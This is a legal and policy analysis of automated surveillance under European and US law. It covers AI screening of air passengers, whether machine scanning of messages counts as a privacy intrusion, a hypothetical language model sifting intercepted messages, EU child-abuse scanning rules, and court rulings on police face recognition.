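Opponents can rely on the court's reasons, because freezing a network does not make it easier to understand. The official still cannot see why it flagged someone, and the passenger still has nothing specific to contest. The criteria must also include exonerating circumstances and avoid indirect discrimination, which is hard to verify if nobody can state the criteria. Rotenberg (2022), a US privacy lawyer, reads the judgment as a "red line" for machine learning techniques, which typically make decisions about people from statistical inferences. The commentary *A Directive altered beyond recognition* interprets the passage as limiting the use of self-learning algorithms to develop the criteria. That would cover training, which happens before the weights are frozen.

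The narrow reading fits the wording of the ban better, but even under that reading a frozen network must meet the duties to explain, review and avoid discrimination, which apply to every program. A short decision tree that software has learned from past cases could meet them if officials can read each branch and have approved it. A large network would probably fail unless the state could show a judge which details in a passenger's record had led the network to flag that person. Methods for doing this exist, but they often give only an approximate answer. The court wrote that it "might" be impossible to understand such a system, so a state that can explain its network could still argue that it complies.

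Freezing a model's weights would probably help even less in Germany. The Federal Constitutional Court uses "self-learning systems" as another name for AI, and its concern about algorithms becoming detached from human programming applies to training as much as to use. The court added that even rigidly programmed systems can be too complex for users to check.

An officer could give a language model a criterion in plain words, such as "flag passengers whose route makes no commercial sense". The officer has fixed this criterion in advance and anyone can read it, but it does not determine how the model weighs a long detour against a cheap fare. Depending on its settings, the model may also give two different answers about the same passenger, and a supplier's update may change the results even if the instruction stays the same. The model can write a reason for each match, but that reason may sound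 convincing without reflecting how the model reached its answer.

A state could avoid much of this by using the model only to extract facts from a record, such as the dates of a trip, and then applying fixed rules to decide whom to flag. An official could check the extracted facts against the original record, and a judge could read the rules.

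## Whether a machine reading everyone's messages is an intrusion

A language model can summarise a message and score its sender for risk without any official reading it. European courts have held that software can intrude on privacy even if no person sees the data, although they treat the intrusion as lighter when software checks the data and deletes it than when people read it. Some judges, philosophers and intelligence agencies have argued instead that nobody loses privacy until a person looks.

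### The argument that only people can intrude

Richard Posner, then a US federal appeals judge, argued in *Our Domestic Intelligence Crisis* (Posner, 2005) that machine collection and processing of data "cannot, as such, invade privacy". The newspaper article appeared in December 2005, days after the press revealed that the NSA was intercepting Americans' international calls and emails without warrants. Posner wrote that computers first search the data for names, addresses and phone numbers that may have intelligence value. He argued that this sifting protects privacy because it keeps most private data away from human readers, and "a computer is not a sentient being". The privacy blog TeachPrivacy quoted this passage in order to attack it.

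The view that a machine reading messages is not an intrusion has some merit. People need not fear that a program will gossip about them. Email companies have scanned messages for spam for decades, and few people feel watched by the filter. The philosopher Kevin Macnish defended a related position in 2018, arguing that people lose privacy only when someone actually accesses information about them, though he thought mass collection could be wrong for other reasons.

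Intelligence agencies have used the same idea to define their powers. Under US Defense Department rules from 1982, electronic data counted as "collected" only once an agency had processed it into intelligible form. In 2013, James Clapper, then US director of national intelligence, compared collection to taking a book off a library shelf and opening it. Since 2016, the department has counted data as collected when an agency receives it. Britain made the same argument in defending bulk interception in *Big Brother Watch*, that collection begins only when data is processed or read.

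### Replies to Posner

One reply is that the software's output can harm people whether or not the software is sentient. The American Civil Liberties Union, a US rights group, argued that an eavesdropper's intelligence matters because it determines what the eavesdropper flags or keeps, and that a smarter observer, "whether man or machine", will pick up more and subtler information about us. In 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's swollen groin for a doctor. Google's software flagged the picture as child abuse, the company closed his account, and the police investigated him before clearing him. Public opinion also seems to depend on who receives the results. In Alan Turing Institute research reported by Computer Weekly, the British public supported security agencies' processing of personal data for operations but opposed their sharing it with political parties or companies.

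Critics also say that being searchable is itself a loss, because an agency that stores everyone's messages can search them next year, under another government, for reasons nobody has yet thought of. If a neighbour copied a woman's diary and locked the copy in a safe, Macnish would say that she had lost control of the diary but not yet her privacy. This distinction matters little in European law, because the Strasbourg court has long held that storing data about someone's private life is an interference even if nobody uses the data. But the critics' argument does not cover messages that a system scans and deletes within seconds.

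The newest reply to Posner is that software can now do work that used to require an analyst. He had in mind programs that matched names and numbers, which could find a phone number but could not tell a threat from a joke. A language model can summarise an argument between spouses, guess that one of them is ill and rate how angry the other sounds. An analyst who read one message a minute for eight hours would get through 480, so an agency would need almost 21,000 analysts to read ten million messages in a day. Without software, nearly all messages would have gone unread, so software rarely saves people from a human reader, contrary to Posner's assumption.

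This seems to me the weak point of his argument as applied to AI, whether or not a model understands anything. If the state gets the same summary from a program as it would from a human reader, and acts on it in the same way, the person concerned is no better off.

### How Germany's Constitutional Court changed its mind

German judges have ruled both ways on this question in cases about number-plate cameras. The Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Statutory regulations in Hesse and Schleswig-Holstein on automatic number plate recognition void* (2008) reports the first case, which car owners brought against police laws in two states. The court struck down both laws because they barely limited when and why the police could check plates against a list of wanted vehicles. But it held that a driver suffered no interference if the software compared her plate at once, found no match and deleted the reading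 without trace.

Ten years later the court reversed that second point in a case from Bavaria. Under the Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Automatic number plate recognition II* (2018), a scan interferes with the rights of every driver it records, even if there is no match and the system deletes the data immediately. The judges reasoned that the police include the other drivers on purpose, since a check for wanted cars works only if it covers everyone who passes. They added that people in a free society should be able to travel without the state registering them at will and making them account for their honesty. The judges voted five to two for the change.

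In line with Posner's intuition, the court considered the interference much less serious because the comparison took seconds and nobody learned of a non-match. It weighed this against the indefinite number of people the cameras affected, who had given the police no reason to check them, and found parts of the Bavarian law unconstitutional.

The day after the court published its new definition of an interference, Lower Saxony's data protection commissioner demanded that the state shut down a pilot system that measured drivers' average speed over a stretch of road. According to LfD Niedersachsen's *Landesbeauftragte fordert* (2019), the pilot had lost its legal basis, and the legislature now had to authorise such recording expressly. The definition therefore determines whether parliament has to debate such a system.

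The two European courts agree with the later German position. The European Court of Human Rights holds that Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights applies from the moment of interception. The Court of Justice of the European Union holds that automated analysis of everyone's metadata is a serious interference even before anyone is identified. English judges have taken a similar view of police facial recognition cameras that delete unmatched faces.

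US law is closer to Posner's view. In *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005), the Supreme Court held that a drug dog's sniff during a lawful traffic stop is not a search, because it reveals only contraband. The same reasoning could apply to software that recognises only known illegal images. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software had matched four email attachments to known abuse images. A federal appeals court held that a police officer needed a warrant to open them because no Google employee had done so. Other appeals courts have disagreed.

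### What intelligence agencies are known to do with AI

Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, an investigation published in November 2026, gathers public evidence of intelligence agencies' use of AI, mainly in Britain. It includes a 2024 statement by the then heads of the CIA and MI6 that they were using AI for tasks ranging "from summarisation to ideation" and to find key information in large amounts of data. In July 2025 the British government allocated another £330 million over four years to a fund that invests in technology with civilian and security uses. The Financial Times reported in 2021 that Amazon would host data for the British agencies.

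In a 2021 paper on AI ethics, Britain's GCHQ described possible uses of AI, such as mapping trafficking networks and finding signs of grooming in chat rooms. In 2024 Parliament relaxed the rules for intelligence agencies that hold datasets in which people have little expectation of privacy. The agencies had asked for this partly so they could train models.

Privacy International infers from leaked documents, procurement notices and carefully worded public statements that the agencies' AI can "likely" analyse sentiment, map relationships, predict people's movements and identify targets. These inferences are reasonable, but a procurement notice shows what an agency wanted to buy and reveals much less about how it uses the product. It is not publicly known whether any agency runs a language model over everything it intercepts.

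The agencies have at least recognised the question of intrusion. GCHQ commissioned Babuta, Oswald and Janjeva to study AI in national security for RUSI, a London defence think tank. They recorded the view that AI reduces intrusion because officials see less personal data, and the opposing view that the intrusion is the same whether a person or a machine processes the data. Janjeva, Calder and Oswald (2023) later wrote a report for the Alan Turing Institute on the intrusion that automated analytics cause.

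### Ten million messages a day

Suppose an agency intercepts ten million messages a day and instructs a language model to find "messages suggesting that the writer is preparing a violent attack". The model summarises each message in one line and scores it. Analysts see the top 0.01 per cent, or 1,000 messages. The system deletes everything else, including the summaries and scores, by the end of the day. No court has ruled on such a system, so the conclusions about it here are inferred from precedent.

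Interception, the first of the four stages in *Big Brother Watch*, is the same here as it was for GCHQ. It is harder to decide whether the model's summaries belong to the second stage, where software applies selectors, or the third, where analysts examine the results. Read literally, the judgment places them at the second stage, because no analyst has opened anything. But the judges wanted the strongest safeguards at the third stage because that is where the state learns what a message says. If a summary counts as examination, the agency examines ten million messages a day, almost all of them without a specific reason.

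The better answer probably depends on whether the agency keeps the summaries. If it deletes them the same day, the state learns nothing lasting about the senders of the other 9,999,000 messages, and the model is selecting messages, though in an unusually intrusive way. If the agency keeps them, officials have an account of every message and may never need to open the originals. The safeguards for examination and storage should then apply to the summaries too.

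The instruction is also a less predictable selector than an email address, which picks out the same messages whoever runs the search. The messages picked out by the words "preparing a violent attack" depend on the model and the cut-off, so a judge who approves only the wording has not approved the selection. The independent body that authorises the interception should therefore know the type of instruction, the model and the number of messages that analysts will open. An instruction can also identify someone without naming her. "Messages from the doctor who runs the only clinic in the town" is as personal as a phone number and should need the same prior approval inside the agency.

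Under this cut-off, analysts open 1,000 messages every day, even when nobody is planning an attack. If ten of the ten million messages concern an attack and the model finds them all, the analysts still read 990 that do not. An absolute threshold would at least let the number they read fall when there is less to find.

| Criterion | What it would require of the agency's model |
|---|---|
| Grounds | Every instruction stays within the grounds in the statute |
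| Circumstances of interception | The public can learn from the law that software may assess the content of any intercepted message |
| Authorisation | An independent body approves the purpose and the categories of instruction, knowing how the model selects |
| Selection, examination and use | Written rules on who may change an instruction; analysts check the original before relying on a summary |
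| Sharing | The precautions cover summaries and scores as well as messages |
| Duration and destruction | Deletion reaches logs, copies and any data kept for training |
| Supervision | An outside authority can inspect the instructions and test the model |
| Review afterwards | A tribunal can find out whether analysts saw a complainant's messages, and order a remedy |

A supervisor could read every instruction, see who changed it and count the messages that analysts opened. She could plant invented messages to see how they score, or change the names in them to test whether the model rates Muslim senders as more dangerous. A random sample of rejected messages would show what the model misses, but someone would have to read those private messages. Early deletion protects the senders but also destroys evidence that a supervisor might want. She could not reliably establish why one message scored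 97 and another 60, which was also the EU court's worry about self-learning criteria for screening air passengers.

Small changes to the system alter the likely result.

| Variant | Likely result in Strasbourg | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword filter only, with non-matches discarded | Passes, if the other safeguards are in place | This is close to the system the court was prepared to accept in principle |
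| Model scores everyone, then deletes all but the top 1,000 | Unsettled | The court has not said whether machine summaries count as selection or examination |
| Agency keeps summaries of everyone's messages for months | Probably fails | It resembles the general access to content that the court condemned in *Podchasov v. Russia* |
| Analysts ask the model about named people | Passes with prior checks on written reasons, fails without them | The court treated the lack of such checks as a fundamental defect in the British system |

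The third verdict is uncertain, because *Podchasov* did not rule out a different result for a government with better safeguards than Russia's. In the fourth variant, queries about journalists would also need approval from an independent body.

### Scanning private messages for child abuse

The EU is now deciding a similar question for messaging companies. The European Parliament and Council's *temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026) lets messaging and webmail providers voluntarily scan their users' communications for child sexual abuse. Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, lists Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo as companies that do so.

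The companies use two methods. To find known images, they use software that converts each picture into a digital signature, called a hash, and compares it with the hashes of verified abuse images. This reveals little beyond whether there is a match, so Posner's argument is strongest for this method. To find new images, or adults who approach children for sex ("grooming"), they need a classifier to assess what a picture shows or what a conversation suggests.

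EU legislators treated scanning as intrusive even before a person looks at the messages. The regulation's preamble calls voluntary scanning an interference with the privacy of all users. Tools that scan text must be unable "to deduce the substance of the content" and may only detect patterns that point to possible abuse. The agency's model in the example above would fail this condition because it summarises every message. It is unclear how a language model could detect grooming and still meet this condition, since a suspicious pattern in a conversation is hard to separate from what the two people are saying.

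A person must also confirm suspected grooming and new abuse images before the company reports them. The regulation does not require this for known images. Human review protects users against false reports, but it is also an intrusion, because an employee may look at an innocent family's photographs when the software makes a mistake.

These rules are temporary. The European Commission proposed a permanent law in May 2022, and its draft would also have led to client-side scanning, which means scanning on users' own devices before encryption. Rudl's *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (2026) reports that Parliament rejected this, as the member states eventually did. The earlier interim rules lapsed on 3 April 2026, but Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snapchat said they would carry on scanning, according to Agence Europe's *Despite expiry of ePrivacy derogation, four internet giants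 will continue*. CADE's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection* explains that in July the EU restored the legal basis until 3 April 2028 and excluded end-to-end encrypted messages.

The main legal objection is that the scanning is indiscriminate, covering people whom nobody suspects. The EU court has held that general access to the content of communications breaches the essence of privacy, and in 2023 the Council's own legal service warned that the Commission's proposal risked such a breach. Supporters can answer that the court was ruling on access by public authorities, while here companies choose to scan. The German Bar Association rejects the distinction. Its president told Reuter's outlet that mass surveillance without suspicion does not become lawful just because providers carry it out voluntarily. He has a point, since the companies can scan only because a law lifts a prohibition,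 and that law must comply with the Charter. Breyer (2026), in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*, reports that nearly 600 security and privacy scientists have signed a letter against indiscriminate scanning.

Ludvigsen, Nagaraja and Daly (2022), in *YASM (Yet Another Surveillance Mechanism)*, argue that client-side scanning would probably violate the European Convention on Human Rights. One of their arguments is that scanning can never fully achieve its purpose, because an offender who notices it will move to another service. That argument fails because necessity does not require a measure to catch everyone. They offer more useful evidence about reliability, citing tests in which researchers defeated Apple's image-matching software in 90 to 100 per cent of attempts.

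Child-protection groups reply that abused children have rights too, including privacy, and that each shared image harms them again. Case law gives this some support. In *K.U. v. Finland* (2008), the Strasbourg court found a violation because Finnish law gave the police no way to identify whoever had placed a sexual advertisement about a 12-year-old boy. States therefore have a duty to make investigation possible, but the case concerned one suspect and did not require anyone to scan other people's messages. Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations* reports that Europol's director was concerned when the earlier rules were about to lapse. *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law* (O'Keeffe, 2026) reports a similar warning from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes abuse images.

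It is still hard to judge whether the benefit justifies scanning everyone. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026), by the anoni.net community, quotes a civil society group's complaint that the Commission's own assessment gives no clear answer on proportionality. It also describes a leaked German diplomatic cable, according to which at least nine governments want companies to be able to search for known images, new images and grooming, while others would accept a narrower scope. Parliament wants searches only for known material, aimed at particular users and approved in advance by a judge. That is clearly less intrusive, but it cannot find offenders whom nobody yet suspects. Governments also justify bulk interception by the need to find people who are not yet under suspicion.

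Rudl's *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* (2026) reports that negotiators failed to agree on private chats at their sixth round of talks in late September. By November they had provisionally excluded encrypted messages. On 1 December, a leaked paper showed that the Irish presidency of the Council had proposed dropping the explicit protection for encryption from the voluntary rules. According to Reuter, the German Bar Association fears that this would allow client-side scanning. Governments' ambassadors discussed the legislation on 2 December, and the next round of talks is due on 8 December. If that round fails, the interim rules continue until April 2028.

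Matching known images on unencrypted services is the easiest form of scanning to defend, because the software reveals so little about people who don't send them. Using a model to check all users' conversations for signs of grooming is much harder to defend. In *Podchasov*, the European Court of Human Rights objected to weakening encryption for every user, which would be a strong argument against scanning on people's own phones.

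## Rulings on police face recognition

Courts have ruled against police forces that used face recognition without clear rules, and the European Court of Human Rights has condemned its use against a peaceful protester, but courts have not forbidden the police to use it. They have said much less about whether police may scan large crowds week after week. The main case in which a court weighed the harm of live scanning concerned its use on two days in Cardiff.

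The police use facial recognition in two ways. Live facial recognition compares passers-by on camera with a watchlist of people the police want to find. Retrospective facial recognition compares a stored image, such as a photograph of a suspect, with a database after the event. In both cases, the software converts measurements of each face into a set of numbers called a biometric template, then gives each pair of templates a similarity score. The police choose the minimum score that counts as a match. The software flags many innocent people if they set it too low and misses people on the list if they set it too high.

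### S. and Marper: fingerprints and DNA

Face recognition software can only identify a face that is already on file, so the law on police databases matters too. The leading case is the Grand Chamber judgment of the European Court of Human Rights in *S. and Marper v. United Kingdom* (2008). English police had taken fingerprints and DNA from S., an 11-year-old boy accused of attempted robbery, and from Michael Marper, whose partner had accused him of harassment. A court acquitted the boy, and prosecutors dropped the case against Marper after the couple reconciled. The police refused to destroy the records because the law let them keep such data indefinitely, even without a conviction.

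All 17 judges found a violation of Article 8. They accepted that the records helped to solve crimes, but objected that the power to keep them was "blanket and indiscriminate". It applied regardless of the suspect's age or how minor the alleged offence was, it had no time limit, and people had little chance of getting their records removed. The judges also worried that the state was treating innocent people like convicted ones. They decided the case on proportionality and left open whether the law was clear enough. They added that a state claiming a pioneering role in new technology has a special responsibility to strike the right balance.

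In *Gaughran v. United Kingdom* (2020), the court applied similar reasoning to a man convicted of drink-driving in Northern Ireland, where the police intended to keep his DNA profile, fingerprints and photograph indefinitely. The judges took into account that the police could by then run face recognition on such photographs. These two cases limit how long a state may keep someone's face on file, but they do not settle whether police may use a camera to compare a stranger's face with those on file if they delete the stranger's image a second later.

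### Bridges: two days in Cardiff

In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal considered police use of live facial recognition. South Wales Police had used it about 50 times since May 2017, mostly at large public events, and may have scanned half a million faces. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, complained about two occasions in Cardiff when he had been near the cameras.

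On 21 December 2017, the police parked a van in a busy shopping street for eight hours. Their watchlists contained one person suspected of a serious crime, 382 people wanted on warrants and 536 other suspects, in effect everyone the force suspected of a crime. The software produced ten possible matches, two of them wrong, and the police made two arrests. On 27 March 2018, they pointed the cameras at the entrance to a defence exhibition where protesters had caused damage and made hoax bomb calls in previous years. The software correctly recognised a woman with a conviction for one of those hoaxes, and the police took no action against her. Bridges was protesting outside. He originally alleged violations of his freedom of expression and assembly as well, but dropped that part of the case, so the judges never considered whether the cameras discouraged the protest.

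The system immediately deleted the faces and templates of people who did not match, and no officer saw the templates. The lower court still found an interference with Bridges's private life. The police may normally photograph people in a public street without interfering with Article 8 rights, but this software also extracts information that can identify a person uniquely. The judges thought such data was private in itself, even though anyone can see a face, and that capturing and processing it for a moment was enough to interfere with private life. Germany's Constitutional Court had reached the same conclusion about number plates.

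On appeal, the judges placed live facial recognition between ordinary police photography and the DNA database in *S. and Marper*. The technology was new and automated, used sensitive data, and processed huge numbers of people who were of no interest to the police. The judges also accepted that the more intrusive a measure is, the more precise the law must be.

The force's rules did not meet this standard because they let individual officers decide who could go on a watchlist and where to put the cameras. The force's documents listed suspects, people wanted on warrants and vulnerable people, which the court thought clear enough, but also "other persons where intelligence is required", which could mean anyone. They set no criteria for camera locations. The use of the cameras was therefore unlawful. The court called the automatic deletion of non-matches "crucial" and wanted the rules to require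 it, not just describe it. A force could supply the missing rules in its own published policy, without a new Act of Parliament.

Tomlinson (2020), in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police*, notes that the force had also failed to properly assess the risks to people's data and to meet its duty to consider equality. It had never checked for itself whether the software was biased by race or sex.

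Bridges lost on proportionality, however. The court held that the effect on him was negligible, as it would be for any other passer-by whom the police did not stop. It also held that this small effect did not gain weight because many people were affected, since proportionality requires judgement rather than multiplication. The court did not strictly need to decide the point, because it had already found the use unlawful.

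The English court's refusal to consider how many people were scanned is hard to defend as a general rule. If negligible effects on individuals never add up, scanning a whole city every day is no more serious than scanning one street for one morning. The German court took the opposite view in the number-plate case and counted the large number of blameless drivers against the state. The English ruling is easier to accept if it is limited to its facts, which were two deployments, each with fewer than a thousand names on the watchlists.

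### Glukhin: a protester in the Moscow metro

The European Court of Human Rights first ruled on face recognition in *Glukhin v. Russia* (July 2023). The case involved both retrospective and live use against the same man.

1. On 23 August 2019, Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist facing prison for taking part in peaceful protests. The figure held a banner about Kotov's case. Glukhin was alone and caused no disturbance.
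2. Police who were monitoring the internet found photographs and a video of him on a public Telegram channel.
3. By his account, they identified him by running face recognition on those images. They also collected footage of him from cameras in the metro.
4. On 30 August, officers arrested him in the metro. He said they told him that its face recognition cameras had located him.
5. A court fined him 20,000 roubles, then about €283, for failing to notify the authorities. Russian law let people demonstrate alone without notice, but not with an object that they could quickly assemble, and the cardboard figure counted as one.

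Glukhin could not prove that the police had used face recognition, because Russian law did not require them to record it. The court accepted his claim because the government had not explained how else the police could have identified him so quickly, and there were public reports of similar cases.

The judges unanimously found that Russia had violated his freedom of expression and his right to private life. On privacy, they strongly doubted that Russian law was clear enough, because it allowed the authorities to process biometric data in connection with the administration of justice but barely specified when. But they decided the case on whether using face recognition had been necessary. They reasoned that the technology is very intrusive, so a state needs a high level of justification to use it, and the highest level for live use. Russia had used it over a minor offence that endangered nobody.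 The court added that such use could deter people from protesting.

The ruling in Glukhin's case did not forbid police face recognition. The judges accepted that the fight against crime, especially organised crime and terrorism, depends heavily on modern techniques. They left open whether a state with detailed rules and strong safeguards may use live face recognition to find a murderer, and how serious an offence must be to justify this. They also did not consider the other metro passengers, whose faces the cameras presumably scanned in the search for Glukhin.

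### Thompson and Carlo: the London policy

London's Metropolitan Police uses live facial recognition far more than South Wales Police did in those years. On 23 February 2024, its cameras near London Bridge flagged Shaun Thompson, a Black volunteer who works to keep young people away from crime. The software had wrongly matched him to his brother, whom police wanted for breaching bail after he had allegedly caused Thompson grievous bodily harm. The officers doubted the match but still questioned Thompson, and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give his fingerprints. According to Big Brother Watch's *Met Police face major legal challenge over use of live facial recognition*, they held him for almost 30 minutes although he had shown them several identity documents.

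Thompson sued with Silkie Carlo of Big Brother Watch, who said she had stayed away from a demonstration at the King's Coronation because of the cameras. In September 2024 the Met replaced its policy. The claimants then withdrew their complaints about the old policy in a settlement that included a payment to Thompson, and challenged the new one. The court therefore never decided whether the police had stopped Thompson lawfully.

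Two High Court judges, Holgate and Farbey (2026), in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, dismissed the challenge on 21 April 2026. The new policy permits live facial recognition for three purposes only:

- policing "hotspots", which are small areas with high or fast-rising crime, or where missing persons are likely to be
- protecting critical infrastructure, such as Heathrow Airport, or a public event that intelligence suggests is under threat, such as the Notting Hill Carnival
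- finding a particular person whom specific intelligence places at a location.

The Met finds crime hotspots by dividing London into a fixed grid of hexagons, each 400 metres from corner to opposite corner. It scores each hexagon on the number of crimes over three years, the harm they caused and the number of days on which crimes occurred. Neighbouring hexagons affect the score, so a cluster of crimes just across a boundary still counts. A hexagon is a hotspot if its crime rate, or the rate at which crime is rising, is in the top quarter for the local police command area. The police may also put cameras on access routes within about 300 metres of a hotspot.

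The claimants argued that this let the police choose almost any busy place. Their expert, the mathematician Martin Utley, first estimated that hotspots and their surroundings covered 85 per cent of London, and later, counting only roads and paths, 62 per cent. The Met replied that hotspots covered 25 per cent and that it could place cameras in only 7.6 per cent. Part of the gap may arise because a hexagon can qualify through either high or rising crime. The judges refused to admit Utley's reports. In their view, the share of London that a policy covers has no bearing on whether it is arbitrary. They also accepted the Met's evidence that it chooses places based on crime rather than how busy they are. Both a packed shopping centre and a much quieter street in Thornton Heath had qualified, while Tower Bridge would not.

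The judges approved the policy partly because, unlike the rules in *Bridges*, it has published criteria for why, against whom and where the police may use the cameras, and a deployment has to meet all of them. Officers may use "operational experience" to identify a hotspot, but the judges took this to mean the accumulated knowledge of the force rather than the "hunch" of a single officer, which the Strasbourg court had found insufficient in *Gillan* (2010), a British stop-and-search case.

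The policy also partly links the watchlist to the location. If robbery is a main problem in a hotspot, the police may list people they suspect of robbery. They may also add people suspected of serious crime, people wanted by the courts and certain supervised offenders, whether or not they have any connection with the area. The judges thought this did no extra harm to innocent passers-by, since the cameras would scan them anyway, but that is doubtful because in tests described in the same judgment, a list of 10,000 names produced about ten times as many false matches as a list of 1,000.

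Under the Metropolitan Police's policy, a senior officer must assess proportionality before each deployment and refuse permission if a less intrusive method would do. The officer must take particular care near clinics, schools and places of worship, and consider whether the cameras might deter people from attending a protest. The policy also makes approval less likely as the number of people affected grows, which is a stricter standard than the Court of Appeal set in *Bridges*.

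Each hexagon on the map is compared only with others in its own command area, so even the safest part of London always has hotspots. This got little attention in court. The rule passes a test of legality because it is clear and leaves little room for arbitrary decisions, but whether a comparatively safe area needs the cameras is a question of necessity.

### What the High Court did not decide

The claimants accepted that the police had the power to use the technology, and did not argue that the policy, or any use of it, was disproportionate. The ruling therefore establishes that the policy is clear enough to count as law, but not that the scanning is necessary or proportionate. The judges did not discuss *Glukhin*, so no English court has yet applied the requirement in that case for the highest level of justification to the Met's cameras. The force could struggle to meet that requirement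 because its list of hotspot offences ranges from terrorism to theft.

William Page, a legal scholar writing on the law blog Inforrm, identifies other gaps:

- **Discrimination.** The claimants suggested that the police might send the cameras disproportionately to areas where ethnic minorities live, but barely developed the argument. Page calls this a missed opportunity.
- **Reused watchlists.** The Met's lists held between about 10,000 and 17,000 names in 2023 and 2024, and some lists used in different places were exactly the same size. The judges accepted that the police may have used one list twice, but said that this concerned how officers applied the policy.
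- **Fixed cameras.** The judges declined to speculate about permanent systems, although the Met had already installed one in Croydon, in south London.

The last gap became more important in June, when the Met announced plans to mount cameras on lampposts and similar structures in the West End and Soho by the end of the year, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). People have some chance of avoiding a van that comes for a day, but someone who works in Soho cannot easily avoid a permanent camera and may pass it several hundred times a year.

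Thompson and Carlo said on the day of the ruling that they would appeal, according to Local Government Lawyer. Carlo wants the police to reserve the cameras for the most serious cases. By 30 April, Big Brother Watch was asking supporters to fund the appeal (*Facial recognition fight is NOT over*, 2026).

### A protest photograph in Vienna

Austria's data protection authority ruled in 2026 on the retrospective use of face recognition by police. In March 2023, police in Vienna photographed a man at a climate protest against a gas conference. Voice of Vienna's *Austrian Police Face Backlash Over Illegal Facial Recognition* (2026) reports that he had refused to show identification. The police used face recognition to compare the photograph with a central database. They opened criminal proceedings against him for resisting state authority but later dropped them. He learned about the face recognition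 only because he asked to see his data.

The digital rights group epicenter.works, which brought his complaint, describes the outcome in *Austrian Data Protection Authority finds police's use of ex post facial recognition*. The database contained more than 600,000 faces. The police relied on a broadly worded provision that lets them compare identification data. Parliament wrote it for fingerprint records, and it does not mention face recognition. The authority found the provision insufficient under the EU directive on police data, which requires national law to specify the purposes of the processing and the data involved. The police pointed to their internal safeguards, but the authority held that the safeguards have to be in the law itself.

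The group concludes that every search since 2020 that relied on this provision was unlawful. This conclusion follows from the authority's reasoning, though the decision concerned one man. The interior ministry has said it will appeal.

British judges have been more lenient about the form the law must take, accepting a police force's own published policy. In *Bridges*, the UK's data protection regulator made an argument much like the one that succeeded in Vienna, based on the British statute that implemented the same EU directive. The Court of Appeal might have had to be stricter if it had considered this argument, but it declined to do so because the argument fell outside the grounds of appeal.

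The same regulator is in a separate dispute with Clearview AI, a US company that has built a huge searchable database of faces from images on the internet. Burt (2026), in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*, reports that the company is contesting a fine, arguing that its technology does not monitor people's behaviour and that an order to delete data could end its business. The outcome could affect which databases remain available for the police to search, but it will not decide what the police may do, because the dispute is about a company's duties.

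### The factors that decided the cases

| Case | Purpose | Watchlist or database | Place | Live or retrospective | Legal basis | What decided it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *S. and Marper* (2008) | Solving future crimes | Fingerprints and DNA, including those of people never convicted | None | Neither; stored records | A statute with almost no limits | Blanket retention was disproportionate |
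| *Bridges* (2020) | Finding suspects and other people of interest | Hundreds of names, with an open-ended category | A shopping street and an exhibition | Live | General law and vague local policies | No clear rules on who or where |
| *Glukhin* (2023) | Punishing a minor breach of protest rules | Unknown | The Moscow metro | Both | A very broadly worded statute | The offence was too trivial and the protest peaceful |
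| *Thompson and Carlo* (2026) | Finding people for three permitted uses | More than 10,000 names, in defined categories | Hotspots, protected sites and events, places named by intelligence | Live | General law and a detailed published policy | The policy limited discretion enough |
| Austrian decision (2026) | Identifying a protester | More than 600,000 faces | A protest in Vienna | Retrospective | A general provision written for fingerprints | No specific basis or safeguards in the law |

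Three of the five rulings were decided on legality, a problem that a government or police force can fix by writing better rules. That would not have been enough in *S. and Marper* or *Glukhin*. The British government had to start deleting innocent people's records, and Russia could not have fixed the violation by rewording its law, because Glukhin's cardboard figure was not a serious threat.

The purpose of police face recognition seems to matter more than whether it is live or retrospective. The European Court of Human Rights said that live use needs more justification, which makes sense because the cameras scan everyone who passes and can lead officers straight to a person. But a live system that deletes non-matches leaves most people anonymous, while a retrospective search is meant to identify someone. When the police photograph a man at a demonstration and search for his name, he loses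 the anonymity that people in a crowd usually have. The database they search can also contain hundreds of thousands of people who were nowhere near the demonstration.

Using face recognition openly also helped the British forces in court. They put up signs and announced most deployments in advance, and the judges treated this as a reason to require less detailed law than for secret surveillance. Glukhin and the man in Vienna had no such warning. But the British warnings did not reach everyone. The Court of Appeal accepted that many people in Cardiff had probably not realised that the cameras were scanning them, and Bridges said he saw no signs before he was within range.

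### The police case and the critics' answer

The police argue that they are looking for people they already have good reason to find, including some whom courts have ordered them to arrest. An officer in a crowd cannot remember thousands of faces, but the software can check for them all and immediately discard the faces that do not match. An officer must look at each match before acting, and under the Met's policy an alert is not normally enough for an arrest. The Met's commissioner, Mark Rowley, called the High Court ruling a "significant and important victory for public safety", according to Nub News' *Met Police win landmark court case over use of live facial recognition*. In Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026), he warns that policing will fail if it cannot use technology to keep pace with criminals. Britain's Equality and Human Rights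 Commission, which intervened in the case to criticise the policy, agrees that responsible use can help to prevent crime.

Critics answer that nearly everyone the cameras scan has done nothing wrong, and that an innocent person may have to prove it when the software is mistaken. Thompson described his experience as "stop and search on steroids" and said that real criminals already know how to dodge the cameras. The Commission wants stronger justification for using the cameras at protests. Campaigners also object that the Met is expanding its use of the technology before Parliament has legislated. In Computer Weekly's *Met pushes ahead with major facial-recognition expansion* (2026), critics accuse the police of "rushing ahead" without regulation.

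The police have the stronger argument about a single passer-by whom nobody stops, and a man under a court order for arrest has a weak claim to walk past unnoticed. But this does not show that the cameras are necessary, because the police may know where some of the people on the list live and could go to their homes instead. The Met's policy requires officers to consider such alternatives each time, and the claimants in 2026 did not ask the court to check how well they do so.

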